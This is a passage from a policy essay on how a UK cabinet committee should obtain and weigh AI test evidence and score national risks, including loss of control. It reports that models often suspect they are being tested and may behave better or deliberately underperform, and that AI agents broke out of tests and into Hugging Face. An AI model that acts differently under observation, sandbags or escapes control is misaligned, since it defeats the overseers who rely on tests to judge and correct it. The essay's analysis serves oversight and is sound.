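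Supporters of compulsion want to replace such improvised decisions with rules. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes hazard levels for AI models, like those for nuclear facilities, with required safeguards at each level. Government examiners would work inside the companies, much as Pentagon staff work inside weapons factories. In Britain, Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* calls on the government to keep Labour's 2024 manifesto promise to impose binding rules on the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models.

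The strongest argument for compulsory testing is that a voluntary system lets the companies that most need testing decline it, such as a developer with an embarrassing result. But Britain has less power than America to compel testing, because the leading developers are mostly American and could keep a model out of the British market rather than hand it over. Attackers could still use that model against British hospitals.

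A good law would treat government testers' access to models separately from any power to approve or delay their release. It would require developers above a certain size to give testers early access to new models and to report serious incidents. A power to delay a release would need its own safeguards, such as a time limit, published reasons and a right of appeal to a court. The Center for American Progress wants similar safeguards for any restriction on a model. Britain could introduce the access requirement on its own, but it would be far more effective if several allied countries adopted it together.

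Neither approach guarantees good evidence. A company can obey an access law and still supply a version of its model that is hard to test, so the law should specify what testers need, including a version that doesn't refuse requests and enough computing time.

### How to read a negative result

If testers ask a model 60 times to break into a copy of a hospital network and it fails every time, a minister can conclude that the model probably succeeds less than about 5 per cent of the time, but not that it can't do it.

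The same reasoning applies to a flood wall that has gone a century without a breach. If each attempt has a chance p of success, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. For 60 attempts, that chance falls to 5 per cent when p is 4.9 per cent, so 4.9 per cent is the highest plausible success rate at 95 per cent confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a quick approximation of this upper limit.

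An attacker can try many times, so even a low success rate may not be reassuring. The last column below shows the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts if the true rate equals that limit.

| Attempts, all failures | Highest plausible success rate | Chance that 100 real attempts include a success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Almost certain |
| 60 | 4.9% | 99% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

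The true rate could be much lower, even zero. The table shows only what the tests have failed to rule out.

The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent, and they often aren't. Suppose the testers tried each of six methods ten times. If a method that fails once nearly always fails again, they have learned little more than they would have from six attempts, and the limit rises to about 39 per cent. A criminal who finds a seventh method may succeed much more often. The secretariat should ask how many different methods the testers used as well as how many attempts they made.

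A harder problem is that models often suspect they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend, in 96 per cent of cases. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in real use, or deliberately do worse at a dangerous task. Repeating the test does not help, because it only produces more evidence of how the model behaves under observation.

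*Personal Statement on AI Risk*, by an OpenAI researcher with over fifteen years in the field, argues that experiments will soon reveal almost nothing new about how models would behave without human constraints. This seems right for some questions, such as whether a model would resist being switched off, but too pessimistic for others. If a model breaks into the test network, testers learn that it is able to, even if it suspected it was being tested. Such a suspicion also does not prove that the model changed its behaviour.

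A test that shows a model can do something is strong evidence of that ability, but a test that finds no bad behaviour is much weaker evidence that the model will behave well. Records from real use can fill part of this gap, because real work, such as doing a customer's accounts, gives a model fewer signs that it is being tested. Most of these records are held only by the companies, so incident reports are at least as important as early access to models.

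### The cryptography review of late 2026

In one case, experts judged an alarming AI result within days. Most encryption in use today relies on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve. *Lattice cryptography*, one of the main replacements, relies on problems about grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, which seem hard even for quantum computers. Two American standards depend on it, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures.

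On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers of lattice results that an internal Claude model had found. Three supported the security of some lattice systems. The fourth described a new attack, as The Record reported in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026). The attack is a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems with a regular structure in "quasi-polynomial" time. As the problem gets bigger, the work grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size, but far more slowly than cryptographers would like. Governments have begun a long and expensive move to lattice systems, so they needed to know whether the attack broke the standards.

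The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, responded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The panel found that the attack did not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, but it expected the attack to improve and advised everyone to keep moving to quantum-resistant systems. The assessment is dated November, so it must have come out on the same day as the papers, which suggests that the panel had seen them in advance.

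On 3 December the National Institute of Standards and Technology said in its *NIST Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* (2026) that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. Ministers had a technical judgement on the first day and an official one three days later.

Several things made this possible. The proofs were in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so reviewers could study the consequences without first spending months looking for errors. The standards were public and precise, which gave the panel a definite question to answer. The specialists were ready to start, and one agency was clearly responsible for saying whether the standards were still safe.

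Another warning that week was much harder to check. On 2 December the American government said that AI companies had made discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", according to *AISN #87* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI later confirmed that they had each found flaws in encryption used across the internet. American officials urged a faster move to quantum-resistant systems but saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that these discoveries were separate from the lattice papers, as The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

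A busy minister could easily have confused the lattice papers with the other discoveries, and keeping such cases apart is a basic task for the secretariat. The lattice papers were public and concerned the new systems, while the other discoveries were secret and concerned systems already in use. Both led to the same advice, to keep moving to the new systems, but outsiders could check the reasoning only for the lattice results.

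Biology and AI control have nothing like a machine-checked proof, so reviews in those fields will be slower. A committee can still copy the rest by recruiting small panels of cleared experts before they are needed, agreeing with companies that the panels will see serious findings early, and naming the official who has to give the government's answer.

### The letter of 29 November

*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) shows how technical advice can reach a leader. The institute's two directors wrote four pages, short enough that a prime minister could be expected to read them.

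The letter also contains measurements. The Institute had found that the length of the hacking tasks AI could complete on its own was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, with newer models, the doubling time had fallen below five months, and the strongest models since then have improved even faster (Woollacott, 2026, *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*). Task length grows almost threefold in a year if it doubles every eight months and more than fivefold if it doubles every five, so a department that planned its defences around the earlier figure would fall behind within a year.

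In their judgements about the future, the directors wrote that AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times. They were highly uncertain about their warning that AI could outgrow human control, so the doubling times deserve much more trust, although they come from tests and not from real attacks.

The letter came out on 30 November, the day Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee. Besides announcing the AI Cabinet Committee, he called for an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office listed four aims. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those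 risks, and people who would misuse AI should be kept from getting it. The Institute will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

The letter deserves limited credit, because Burnham had already spoken to the heads of two AI companies the day before its date, and to the Institute in the preceding days. The £500 million for testing, cyber defences and public services came from an earlier Budget. Burnham asked companies to be open and offered them the Institute's help with evaluations, but did not announce that they would have to accept it. Still, the four-page letter seems to have had a good result, helping to move AI up the agenda and giving the public the reasons.

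### One paper for ministers

A letter from testers gives only their view. To make a decision, the committee needs one paper that also includes evidence from intelligence agencies and companies, because ministers who receive three separate reports will tend to remember the most dramatic one.

The secretariat should start by sending the same question to all three groups. Each group should answer in half a page before seeing the others' answers. Otherwise the intelligence analysts may adopt the testers' view, and the committee will mistakenly treat the two answers as independent.

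Next, officials trace each important claim to its origin. If an intelligence report and a test summary both cite the same company blog post, they count as one source. Officials then bring the testers and analysts together to discuss any disagreement, and ask the company about the points they can safely share. They should not average conflicting judgements, because ministers often most need to know why the judgements differ.

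Suppose the question is whether criminals could use a new model to shut down a regional hospital network within six months. The finished paper might look like this.

| Part of the paper | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Answer | Probably yes, if they can get round the model's safeguards. |
| Testers | Without refusals, the model took over a copy of the network in 3 of 20 attempts. With refusals, it failed in all 60. |
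| Intelligence | Two gangs are trying to buy access through stolen accounts. There is no sign that either has succeeded, but the agencies follow only some of the gangs. |
| Company | It closed 40 suspicious accounts last month. It has not let officials see the records. |
| Disagreement | The company thinks its safeguards will hold. The testers expect someone to get round them within weeks. |
| What would change the answer | A working jailbreak for sale, or a successful attack on a smaller hospital. |
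| Decision | Should the health ministry pay for emergency software repairs now, or wait for the next test? |

The paper itself should explain the 60 failures in a sentence, since ministers are likely to read them as proof of safety. It should also state how good the evidence is, separately from how likely the event is, so that officials can score the risk properly.

The testers and analysts should check the final wording. Two rounds of editing can turn "we found no evidence that the gangs have access" into "the gangs do not have access", and the analysts may be the only people who notice. The testers and analysts should correct such errors but leave the options to the secretariat, whose job is to write them.

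One tester and one analyst should attend the meeting, because ministers will ask questions that the papers don't answer. The secretariat needs to reserve their time early. The Business and Trade Committee (2026), a group of MPs, asked in July to meet the AI Security Institute and waited almost two months for confirmation. The summer break may explain some of the delay, but a security committee cannot wait that long when a model is due for release the following week.

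Finally, the paper should give the exact version of the model on its first page, and a date after which ministers should stop relying on the paper. If the developer updates the model a few days later, the 60 failures will relate to a version that is no longer in use.

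## Scoring likelihood, impact and confidence

A paper on hospital attacks helps ministers respond to that risk, but they also have to decide whether floods or vaccines need the money more. Officials must therefore score very different risks in the same way. Britain does this in the National Security Risk Assessment, a classified document on the most serious risks to the country. The government publishes a less detailed version, the National Risk Register, whose current edition came out on 14 July 2026 (UK government, *National Risk Register 2026*, 2026).

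### The British method

Each risk has a lead department, which starts by writing a *reasonable worst-case scenario*. This is the worst plausible version of an event, leaving out highly unlikely variants. For river flooding, the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) describes a two-week flood in a large urban area that cuts off electricity and telecommunications for several weeks. According to internal guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), every risk needs such a scenario because officials could otherwise compare the best case for some risks with the worst case for others.

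The department then estimates the chance that the scenario will happen at least once in a set period. The period is five years for accidents and natural hazards but two for malicious risks, such as cyberattacks, because attackers can change their plans and methods quickly. The department scores impact separately. The table shows the bands in the UK government's *National Risk Register 2025 edition* (2025), and the 2026 guide uses the same likelihood bands.

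| Score | Likelihood | Impact | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Over 25% | Catastrophic | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions of pounds |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Minor | 1–8 | Millions |

Both scales are roughly logarithmic. Each step up means about five times the likelihood, five times the deaths or ten times the cost.

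Officials score seven kinds of impact from 0 to 5: human welfare, essential services, the economy, the environment, security, public behaviour and international relations. They then combine the seven scores into one. The guide gives no formula for this, but says the most severe consequences largely determine the result.

For a malicious risk, analysts assess the attackers' intent and capability and the target's vulnerability. If the risk were a criminal gang attacking a hospital, they would ask whether the gang wants to attack hospitals, whether it has the skill, and how easily it could break into the hospital's software. They turn the answers into a percentage likelihood, so the register can show attacks and floods on the same chart.

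Because the periods differ, that comparison underrates attacks relative to natural hazards. Suppose an attack has a 12 per cent chance of happening within two years, which scores 4. If the rate stays constant, the chance over five years is 1 − 0.88^2.5, or about 27 per cent, which would score 5.

Panels of outside experts then challenge the scores. Each panel has an independent chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026). The experts look for weak evidence and for impact scores that don't match those of similar risks. Their work matters because departments assess their own risks, and a high score may create a lot of work for the department that gives it.

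Scores can be badly wrong even after expert review. The UK government rated the impact of a water infrastructure failure as minor, the lowest level, in its 2025 register and as catastrophic, the highest, in 2026. On the cost scale, that is the difference between millions of pounds and tens of billions. The government explained that further analysis had found much more significant effects on essential services than it had expected. Engineers have run water systems for well over a century, so ministers should expect errors at least as large in scores for AI.

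### How the Dutch weigh several criteria

In the Netherlands, a network of research institutes and government bodies, the Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid, scores the risks. Its scoring guide, *Leidraad risicobeoordeling Rijksbrede Risicoanalyse Nationale Veiligheid* (2022), lists the foreign policy institute Clingendael, an economic research firm and both Dutch intelligence services among its contributors. A ministry therefore has less chance to play down a risk that would cost it money.

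Experts score each scenario's impact and likelihood on five-point scales and plot the results on a chart, as Nas describes in a Dutch thesis. Analysts then examine what the country would need to cope with the scenarios and recommend which capabilities to strengthen.

The Dutch method also gives each criterion a weight, which makes the relative importance of different harms explicit. A scenario's total impact is the sum of each score multiplied by its weight. Here is an invented example with scores out of 100.

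| | Deaths | Cost | Political stability | Total with equal weights | Total if stability counts for half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on benefit payments | 10 | 30 | 80 | 40 | 50 |
| Large flood | 60 | 70 | 10 | 47 | 38 |

The flood ranks higher if the three criteria count equally, and the attack ranks higher if stability counts for half. Both rankings are defensible because the weights express what people value. The Dutch method was therefore tested with several sets of weights to find out which rankings stayed the same. If a risk comes near the top under every reasonable set, ministers can prepare for it without first settling their disagreements about values.

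The choice of criteria also affects how risks rank. In 2019 the network's *Internationale Rechtsorde als zesde Nationaal Veiligheidsbelang* made the international legal order a sixth national security interest with its own impact criteria. A cyberattack that broke a treaty could then rank higher than before, even if it did the same damage to computers.

A weighted total can hide a terrible result on one criterion among mild results on the others. The British rule that the worst consequences drive the score avoids this. A committee could use the British scale for a first look at every AI risk, then try different weights on the five or six most serious.

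### Words for probability

Ministers often prefer words to percentages, but people understand the same words differently. Sherman Kent, who led the CIA's estimates office in the 1950s, asked colleagues what they had meant by a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia. They had all agreed on the phrase, yet their answers ranged from a 20 to an 80 per cent chance.

Intelligence agencies now tie each phrase for likelihood to a range of probabilities. British analysts use the probability yardstick, and American analysts follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, a set of analytic standards from 2015. The British figures below are from the risk register.

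| British phrase | Range | American phrase | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% | Likely | 55–80% |
| Realistic probability | 40–50% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Highly unlikely | 5–25% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Remote chance | 0–5% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

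Differences in how countries define probability terms can mislead allies who share reports. An American "unlikely" can mean a 42 per cent chance, which a British analyst would call a "realistic probability". The secretariat should always put the percentage beside the phrase.

The register's top likelihood score, 5, matches the yardstick poorly because it covers everything from "unlikely" to "almost certain". The UK government explains that all the risks in its assessment are relatively unlikely, which is reasonable for a reservoir collapse. But if AI raised the chance of a cyberattack from 30 to 90 per cent, the score would still be 5.

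*Confidence* describes how good the evidence behind an estimate is, and officials should state it separately from the estimate. Anyone can say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads. An analyst might also put the chance that a gang has stolen a particular AI model at 50 per cent, but only because there is almost no evidence either way, so confidence in that estimate would be low.

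Confidence in an estimate affects how far it should move after a new event. Suppose two departments each put the yearly chance of an attack at 8 per cent. One relies on evidence equivalent to 200 years of observation, with 16 attacks, and the other on evidence equivalent to only ten years. If an attack happens the following year, the first estimate rises to only about 8.5 per cent, while the second doubles to about 16 per cent. A minister with a low-confidence estimate should therefore spend some money on better evidence and avoid commitments that would be hard to reverse.

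Directive 203 bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. A reader told "We have moderate confidence that an attack is likely" could easily blend the two into a vague "maybe". The British register gives separate confidence ratings for likelihood and impact, based on the quality of the evidence, the assumptions and outside events that could change the assessment. On each risk's chart, lines extending from the dot show how uncertain its position is.

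### Scoring an attack on benefit payments

The November attack on Britain's work and pensions ministry forced services offline. In a worse attack, a criminal gang could use AI agents to break into the ministry's payment system and corrupt both the system and its back-ups, then demand a ransom. No benefits would go out for 14 days, and four million households would miss a payment. The scenario leaves out a simultaneous failure of the banks, which would be worse but much less likely.

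**All the numbers in this example are illustrative.** A real assessment would take them from the testers, intelligence agencies and companies that supplied the technical evidence.

Because the attack is malicious, the period is two years. The register does not publish a formula for combining intent, capability and vulnerability, but officials can break the attack into steps:

- The chance that a capable gang tries is 60 per cent.
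- If it tries, the chance that its agents reach the payment system is 40 per cent.
- If they do, the chance that the back-ups fail and payments stop for two weeks is 35 per cent.

Multiplying the three estimates gives 0.60 × 0.40 × 0.35, or 8.4 per cent. That scores 4, or "highly unlikely" on the yardstick. With the lowest figures the experts think reasonable, 40, 20 and 20 per cent, the result is 1.6 per cent, which scores 3. With the highest, 80, 60 and 50 per cent, it is 24 per cent, just below the top band.

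Breaking the estimate into steps also shows ministers what they could change. They can do little about the gang's wishes, but tested offline back-ups might cut the last figure from 35 to 5 per cent and lower the overall estimate to 1.2 per cent.

Officials then score the impact.

| Kind of impact | Illustrative effect | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Human welfare | 60 deaths, which alone would score 3, and 1,500 people ill or injured, which scores 4 | 4 |
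| Essential services | Benefit offices close, and doctors and food banks cannot meet demand | 4 |
| Economy | £1.2 billion in emergency loans, lost spending and repairs | 4 |
| Public behaviour | Large protests and panic buying | 4 |
| Security | Police move officers from other work to guard shops and offices | 3 |
| International relations | Brief embarrassment | 1 |
| Environment | None | 0 |

The average is 2.9, which rounds to 3, but the worst effects all score 4. Under the British rule, the overall score should be 4, because the lack of harm to rivers does not reduce the harm to families who cannot buy food.

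The result is a 4 for likelihood and a 4 for impact. For comparison, the 2026 register gives a cyberattack on data centres a 5 to 25 per cent likelihood and a "moderate" impact, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. The experts should require the department to explain why stopping benefits would be worse than that. One good reason is that many claimants have no savings.

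Ministers could then read this summary:

> An AI-driven attack that stops benefit payments for two weeks is highly unlikely by December 2028 (about 8 per cent, with a range of 2 to 24 per cent). Its impact would be significant. We have low confidence in the likelihood because we know little about how many gangs have capable AI agents. We have moderate confidence in the impact because the ministry knows who depends on its payments, but payments have never stopped for that long.

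The likelihood could go out of date within months. Suppose a new model enables three gangs to attack, and all three are certain to try. If each has a 40 per cent chance of getting in and their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.6³, or 78 per cent. The back-ups are the same whoever attacks, so their 35 per cent chance of failing applies once. Without any change at the ministry, the overall likelihood rises to 27 per cent and the score to 5.

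### How a matrix can misrank

A *risk matrix* is a chart that plots likelihood against impact. Many organisations multiply the two scores to rank their risks. The British register only plots the scores and does not describe multiplying them, but a busy reader may multiply them anyway.

| | Chance | Loss | Likelihood × impact | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 1.1% | £1.1 billion | 3 × 4 = 12 | £12.1 million |
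| Risk B | 0.9% | £9 billion | 2 × 4 = 8 | £81 million |

The *expected loss* is the chance multiplied by the loss, or the average loss if the situation arose many times. Risk B's expected loss is almost seven times Risk A's, yet B gets the lower score because the two chances fall just either side of the 1 per cent boundary and the losses, though very different, fall in the same band. Plotting the scores instead of multiplying them does not help, because A still appears closer to the high-risk corner.

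Risks in the same square can differ even more. A risk that scores 3 for likelihood and 4 for impact could have an expected loss anywhere from £10 million (a 1 per cent chance of losing £1 billion) to almost £500 million (nearly a 5 per cent chance of losing £10 billion).

Multiplying the scores also pushes rare catastrophes down the list. A 0.1 per cent chance of losing £30 billion scores 1 × 5 = 5, while a 2.5 per cent chance of losing £300 million scores 3 × 3 = 9, even though the first risk's expected loss is four times as large (£30 million against £7.5 million). The scores behave like logarithms, so adding them makes more sense than multiplying them. Both risks would then score 6, which is still wrong but is a smaller error than ranking the first one lower. Adding would not fix the problem at the band edges, as A would still score 7 and B would score 6.

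Louis Anthony Cox, an American risk analyst, showed mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10 per cent of randomly chosen pairs of risks. When the likelier risks tend to be the less severe ones, a matrix can do worse than guessing. National risks often follow that pattern. Small floods, for example, are more common than enormous ones. Cox did not study government decisions, so his result doesn't show how often matrices have led ministers to wrong decisions, but it is a strong reason not to set budgets by a risk's colour on the matrix.

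The open-ended top band may be the most serious weakness when scoring AI risks. An accident that kills 1,001 people and one that kills a million both score 5 for deaths. If the bands continued to grow fivefold, a million deaths would score 9. In the 2026 matrix, a pandemic that makes half the population ill shares a square with the failure of water infrastructure. A committee that saw only the square would not know how much worse one of them could get.

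The matrix is still useful because it shows dozens of risks on one page, and departments have to explain even a rough score. The UK government describes it as a way to compare risks and inform planning, not as a formula for spending. Ministers may also reasonably fear one huge loss more than several small ones with the same expected cost. The secretariat can keep the matrix and add a list of the ten worst risks with the percentage likelihood, losses and deaths for each, which would have shown that B was worse than A.

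### Official reviews and the government's replies

Other critics have looked at the British assessment itself. The Royal Academy of Engineering reviewed its method for the Cabinet Office in 2021. In December that year a House of Lords committee published *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, and in July 2024 the Covid-19 Inquiry judged the assessment in its first report, on the country's resilience and preparedness.

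They all objected to how the assessment used scenarios. Before COVID-19, the government's pandemic scenario assumed an illness like influenza, and the Inquiry found that officials had relied too heavily on that one scenario and on how likely it was. The Inquiry, like the Academy before it, recommended that the government consider a wider range of scenarios for each risk. The government now plans for diseases that spread by any of five routes, and the register gives several scenarios for some risks, including three kinds of flood. The Cabinet Office is also reviewing the whole method and will consider using multiple scenarios, with changes due from 2027, seven years after the pandemic reached Britain. AI developers may release several generations of models before then.

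The Lords committee complained that the assessment covered only a short period. The government has since clearly improved it by extending the period for accidents and natural hazards from two years to five and setting up a separate analysis of long-term risks.

The reply on links between risks is weaker. The Lords and the Inquiry both found that officials paid too little attention to how one emergency can cause or worsen another. The 2026 register includes eight linked scenarios, and Jarvis (2026), in *National Security*, told Parliament that every update encourages policy makers to look for linked and compound risks. Encouragement may not be enough when the linked risk belongs to another department. In the benefits example, the ministry might estimate the missed payments well but never ask whether supermarkets could cope with panic buying.

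The Lords also complained about secrecy. The government now describes its approach as "transparent by default", and the register covers 95 risks and scenarios. However, it groups some of the most sensitive risks and shows only their average position. A group with one risk that scores 5 and another that scores 1 would appear as a 3, and a hospital manager would not know that it included a possible catastrophe. The register could publish the highest score in each group and still protect the details.

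The Inquiry's most useful finding for AI is that pandemic plans concentrated on coping with a disease that had already spread and did too little to stop the spread. Similarly, an AI scenario that began with agents already inside the payment system could lead departments to plan food parcels and emergency loans without considering how to keep the agents out or who could switch them off. A scenario should begin early enough for the government to prevent the worst of the harm.

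### AI in the National Risk Register

The register covers *acute risks*, discrete events that may need an emergency response. The UK government treats AI as a *chronic risk*, a continuing pressure that wears down the country's security, economy or way of life. Its *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, examines 26 of these risks.

Officials assess chronic risks without scoring their likelihood or impact. They review the evidence, hold workshops on how each risk might develop, and map its links to other risks. This suits a risk like AI's effect on jobs, where it makes little sense to estimate "the chance that it happens at least once in five years".

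The analysis is much less suited to assessing loss of control. Its four pages on AI cover bias, job losses, fraud, disinformation, cyberattacks and the design of biological weapons. It notes that AI may advance faster than safety measures, but it does not discuss systems that people cannot correct or stop. It is also slow to change. The government plans a new analysis before the end of this Parliament, but can update the acute assessment at any time.

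In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. Jarvis (2026), replying for the Cabinet Office in *Artificial Intelligence*, did not say yes or no, but said that the government keeps all the register's risks under review, that the 2025 edition mentions AI as a chronic risk, and that the technology ministry's own AI risk register includes loss of control.

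The next edition came out less than five months later. Its guide still gives AI as an example of a chronic risk. It adds cyberattacks on data centres and water systems, and an entry on "digital resilience failure" with lessons from the worldwide IT outage of July 2024. The new risks it describes do not include loss of control. Lead departments must show how AI and other chronic risks could worsen their acute ones. The government thus treats AI mainly as a risk that makes other emergencies more likely.

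A week after that edition appeared, Burnham's government abolished the technology ministry. The ministry's AI risk register presumably moved to the Cabinet Office with the rest of AI policy, but ministers should confirm who now keeps it. They could also publish a version. The UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA) 2025 edition* (2025) is a similar publication for health, and gives each hazard a worst-case scenario and scores from 1 to 5.

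Some objections to an acute entry for loss of control are sensible. Officials have almost no record from which to estimate its likelihood, and a made-up percentage could look as reliable as the one for floods. Officials also use the register to plan for consequences that many risks share. A hospital without power needs generators, whether a storm or an AI agent caused the failure. A famous scenario can also narrow people's thinking, as the influenza scenario did. If the register described an agent that attacked the power grid, departments might ignore one that quietly altered medical records.

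The first objection also applies to some risks already in the register. The register gives a 5 to 25 per cent chance to "disease X", a pandemic from a pathogen that nobody has identified. Scientists can draw on past pandemics for that estimate, so the comparison with loss of control is imperfect. But the register also allows for wide uncertainty, putting the likelihood of a digital outage anywhere from 1 per cent to more than 25 per cent and its impact anywhere from moderate to catastrophic, as Infosecurity Magazine reported. Officials could give loss of control a similarly wide range, mark the confidence as low, and prepare in ways that don't depend on the exact figure.

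Planning for shared consequences is valuable, but it does not cover everything an AI emergency would need. Engineers can expect a power line repaired after a storm to stay repaired, but an AI agent that was still running might break into the system again or copy itself to another country's servers. The government would have to know which company could stop it, who could order a data centre to disconnect machines, and whom to call abroad. An acute entry would make a lead department responsible for finding this out.

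That department would also have to decide how to score an event without a human attacker. The usual questions about intent fit an AI agent poorly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) usefully adds control to capability and intent when it discusses AI as a source of threat. Officials could ask what the agent can do, how likely it is to pursue something its operators did not want, and how quickly they could stop it. They should use the two-year period even though nobody meant any harm, because the period is shorter to account for how fast the danger changes.

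On balance, the government should add the entry. AI would remain in the chronic analysis for its slower effects, as climate change does even though floods and heatwaves have their own scores. To avoid repeating the mistake with influenza, the entry should include at least two scenarios, perhaps one in which agents shut down a service and another in which they copy themselves widely but do little visible damage at first. Officials could start from a real case, the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. They do not need to wait for the new method in 2027, because they can add a risk to the classified assessment as soon as they have written it up.

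## Working with ministries and regulators

If ministers accept that an AI-driven attack could stop benefit payments for two weeks, the committee has to give a ministry the job of building better back-ups, paying for them and proving that they work. It may also need help from regulators that ministers have no right to command.

### Writing a commission

A *commission* is a written instruction from the committee to a lead department. For the benefits attack it could be a single paragraph, shown here with invented details:

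> The work and pensions ministry will be able to restore benefit payments within 48 hours of an attack that destroys its main system. It will prove this with a full test by 30 June 2027 and may spend up to £40 million from the resilience reserve. The National Cyber Security Centre will lend it two engineers from January. The ministry's top official will bring the test results to the committee's July meeting. If the ministry and the Treasury cannot agree on the money within ten working days, the committee's chair will decide.

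One department leads, because when two share a task, each may wait for the other to act. The commission also specifies a result that people can observe. If the task were only to "strengthen resilience", the ministry could report success just by holding workshops. Recent British figures show how hard it is to choose a good measure. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told Parliament that two pilot programmes had used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in the software of 18 departments. This work is useful, but the total doesn't show whether any of those departments could keep its services running during an attack, since an intruder may need only one flaw that the pilots missed.

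A department given a duty without money has to take the money from other work, and it will usually protect the work its own minister cares about. The British government has funded work on some of its AI findings. After AI agents broke out of several tests over the summer, *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026) listed £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biosecurity and one to build a team that can respond to incidents involving agents. In October the minister said that the government was working with the cyber centre, the AI Security Institute and the culture ministry to plan its response to such incidents. The statement gave no date for finishing the plan, so neither MPs nor a committee could tell whether it was late.

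A department should report back on the agreed date even if the work has failed. Otherwise departments with bad news will ask for more time, and the committee will hear mostly about projects that went well.

Disputes should also have a deadline, because a department that doesn't want a task can often avoid it by prolonging the argument. Ministers should settle arguments about money or responsibility. But if a ministry doubts that an AI agent could get into its payment system, the committee should send the question back to the testers, because the chair's seniority doesn't help answer it.

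### Coordinating, advising and directing

A committee *coordinates* when it gets several bodies to share information and align their plans, while each still makes its own decisions. It *advises* when it gives a body its views and recommendations, and *directs* when it gives an order the body must follow. Officials can easily blur these distinctions. If someone from the secretariat says the committee "wants" the energy regulator to act, the regulator may take this as a suggestion while the minister believes the matter is settled.

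Ministers can direct their own departments, including any inspectors who work inside them. An *independent regulator* has its own legal powers and duties, and ministers cannot normally tell it what to decide. Legislatures set regulators up this way so that companies cannot lobby a minister for a favourable ruling and investors need not fear that the rules will change after every reshuffle. In English law, a court can overturn a regulator's decision if the regulator simply did what a minister told it, so an improper order could delay the safety measure that the minister wanted.

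The committee can still give a regulator its findings, lend it experts and ask for a written reply by a set date. If the regulator replies that it lacks the necessary power, the government can ask the legislature to grant that power.

Regulators may also know things that a security committee doesn't. Bailey (2026), the governor of the Bank of England, warned in *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier* that frontier AI could disrupt the financial system even if nobody used it for an attack. AI tools find so many software flaws that banks will have to install repairs much faster and more often, and hurried repairs cause errors and outages. Bailey was writing about banks, but the same is true of hospitals. If a committee ordered every bank to install every repair within a day, it might cause the failure it was trying to prevent.

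### Who leads for the banks

The governor's letter resulted from MPs' attempt to find out who was in charge. On 25 June 2026 the Treasury Committee, which scrutinises Britain's finance ministry, wrote to the Bank and the National Cyber Security Centre about frontier AI. Parliament published the Treasury Committee's *Correspondence from the Chair to the National Cyber Security Centre* (2026) on 2 September, together with the National Cyber Security Centre's (2026) reply of 16 July.

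The committee asked the Bank which part of the system led for financial services. Bailey answered that cyber resilience in finance was "inherently a shared responsibility" between regulators, the government and the national security authorities. A footnote added that the Treasury was the lead department for the sector's resilience. Both statements are accurate, but the footnote would be more useful to a bank's head of security who needs an urgent decision, because it identifies a single lead department.

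The work went fairly quickly, without anyone having to order it. Anthropic announced Mythos in April. In May the Bank, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how financial firms treat their customers, published practical steps for firms. That month a group that the Bank runs jointly with the banks' trade association brought firms together with the cyber centre and the AI Security Institute, and the group published guidance in June.

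Other sectors may find this harder. Banks lose money when their systems fail, and their supervisors have known them for years. A small water company has fewer specialists and may never have met anyone from the cyber centre. Bailey also pointed out that finance depends on energy and telecommunications, which the Bank does not regulate. A national committee is most useful for this sort of problem because, unlike the Bank, it can ask the energy ministry to prioritise the banks' power supply.

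### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

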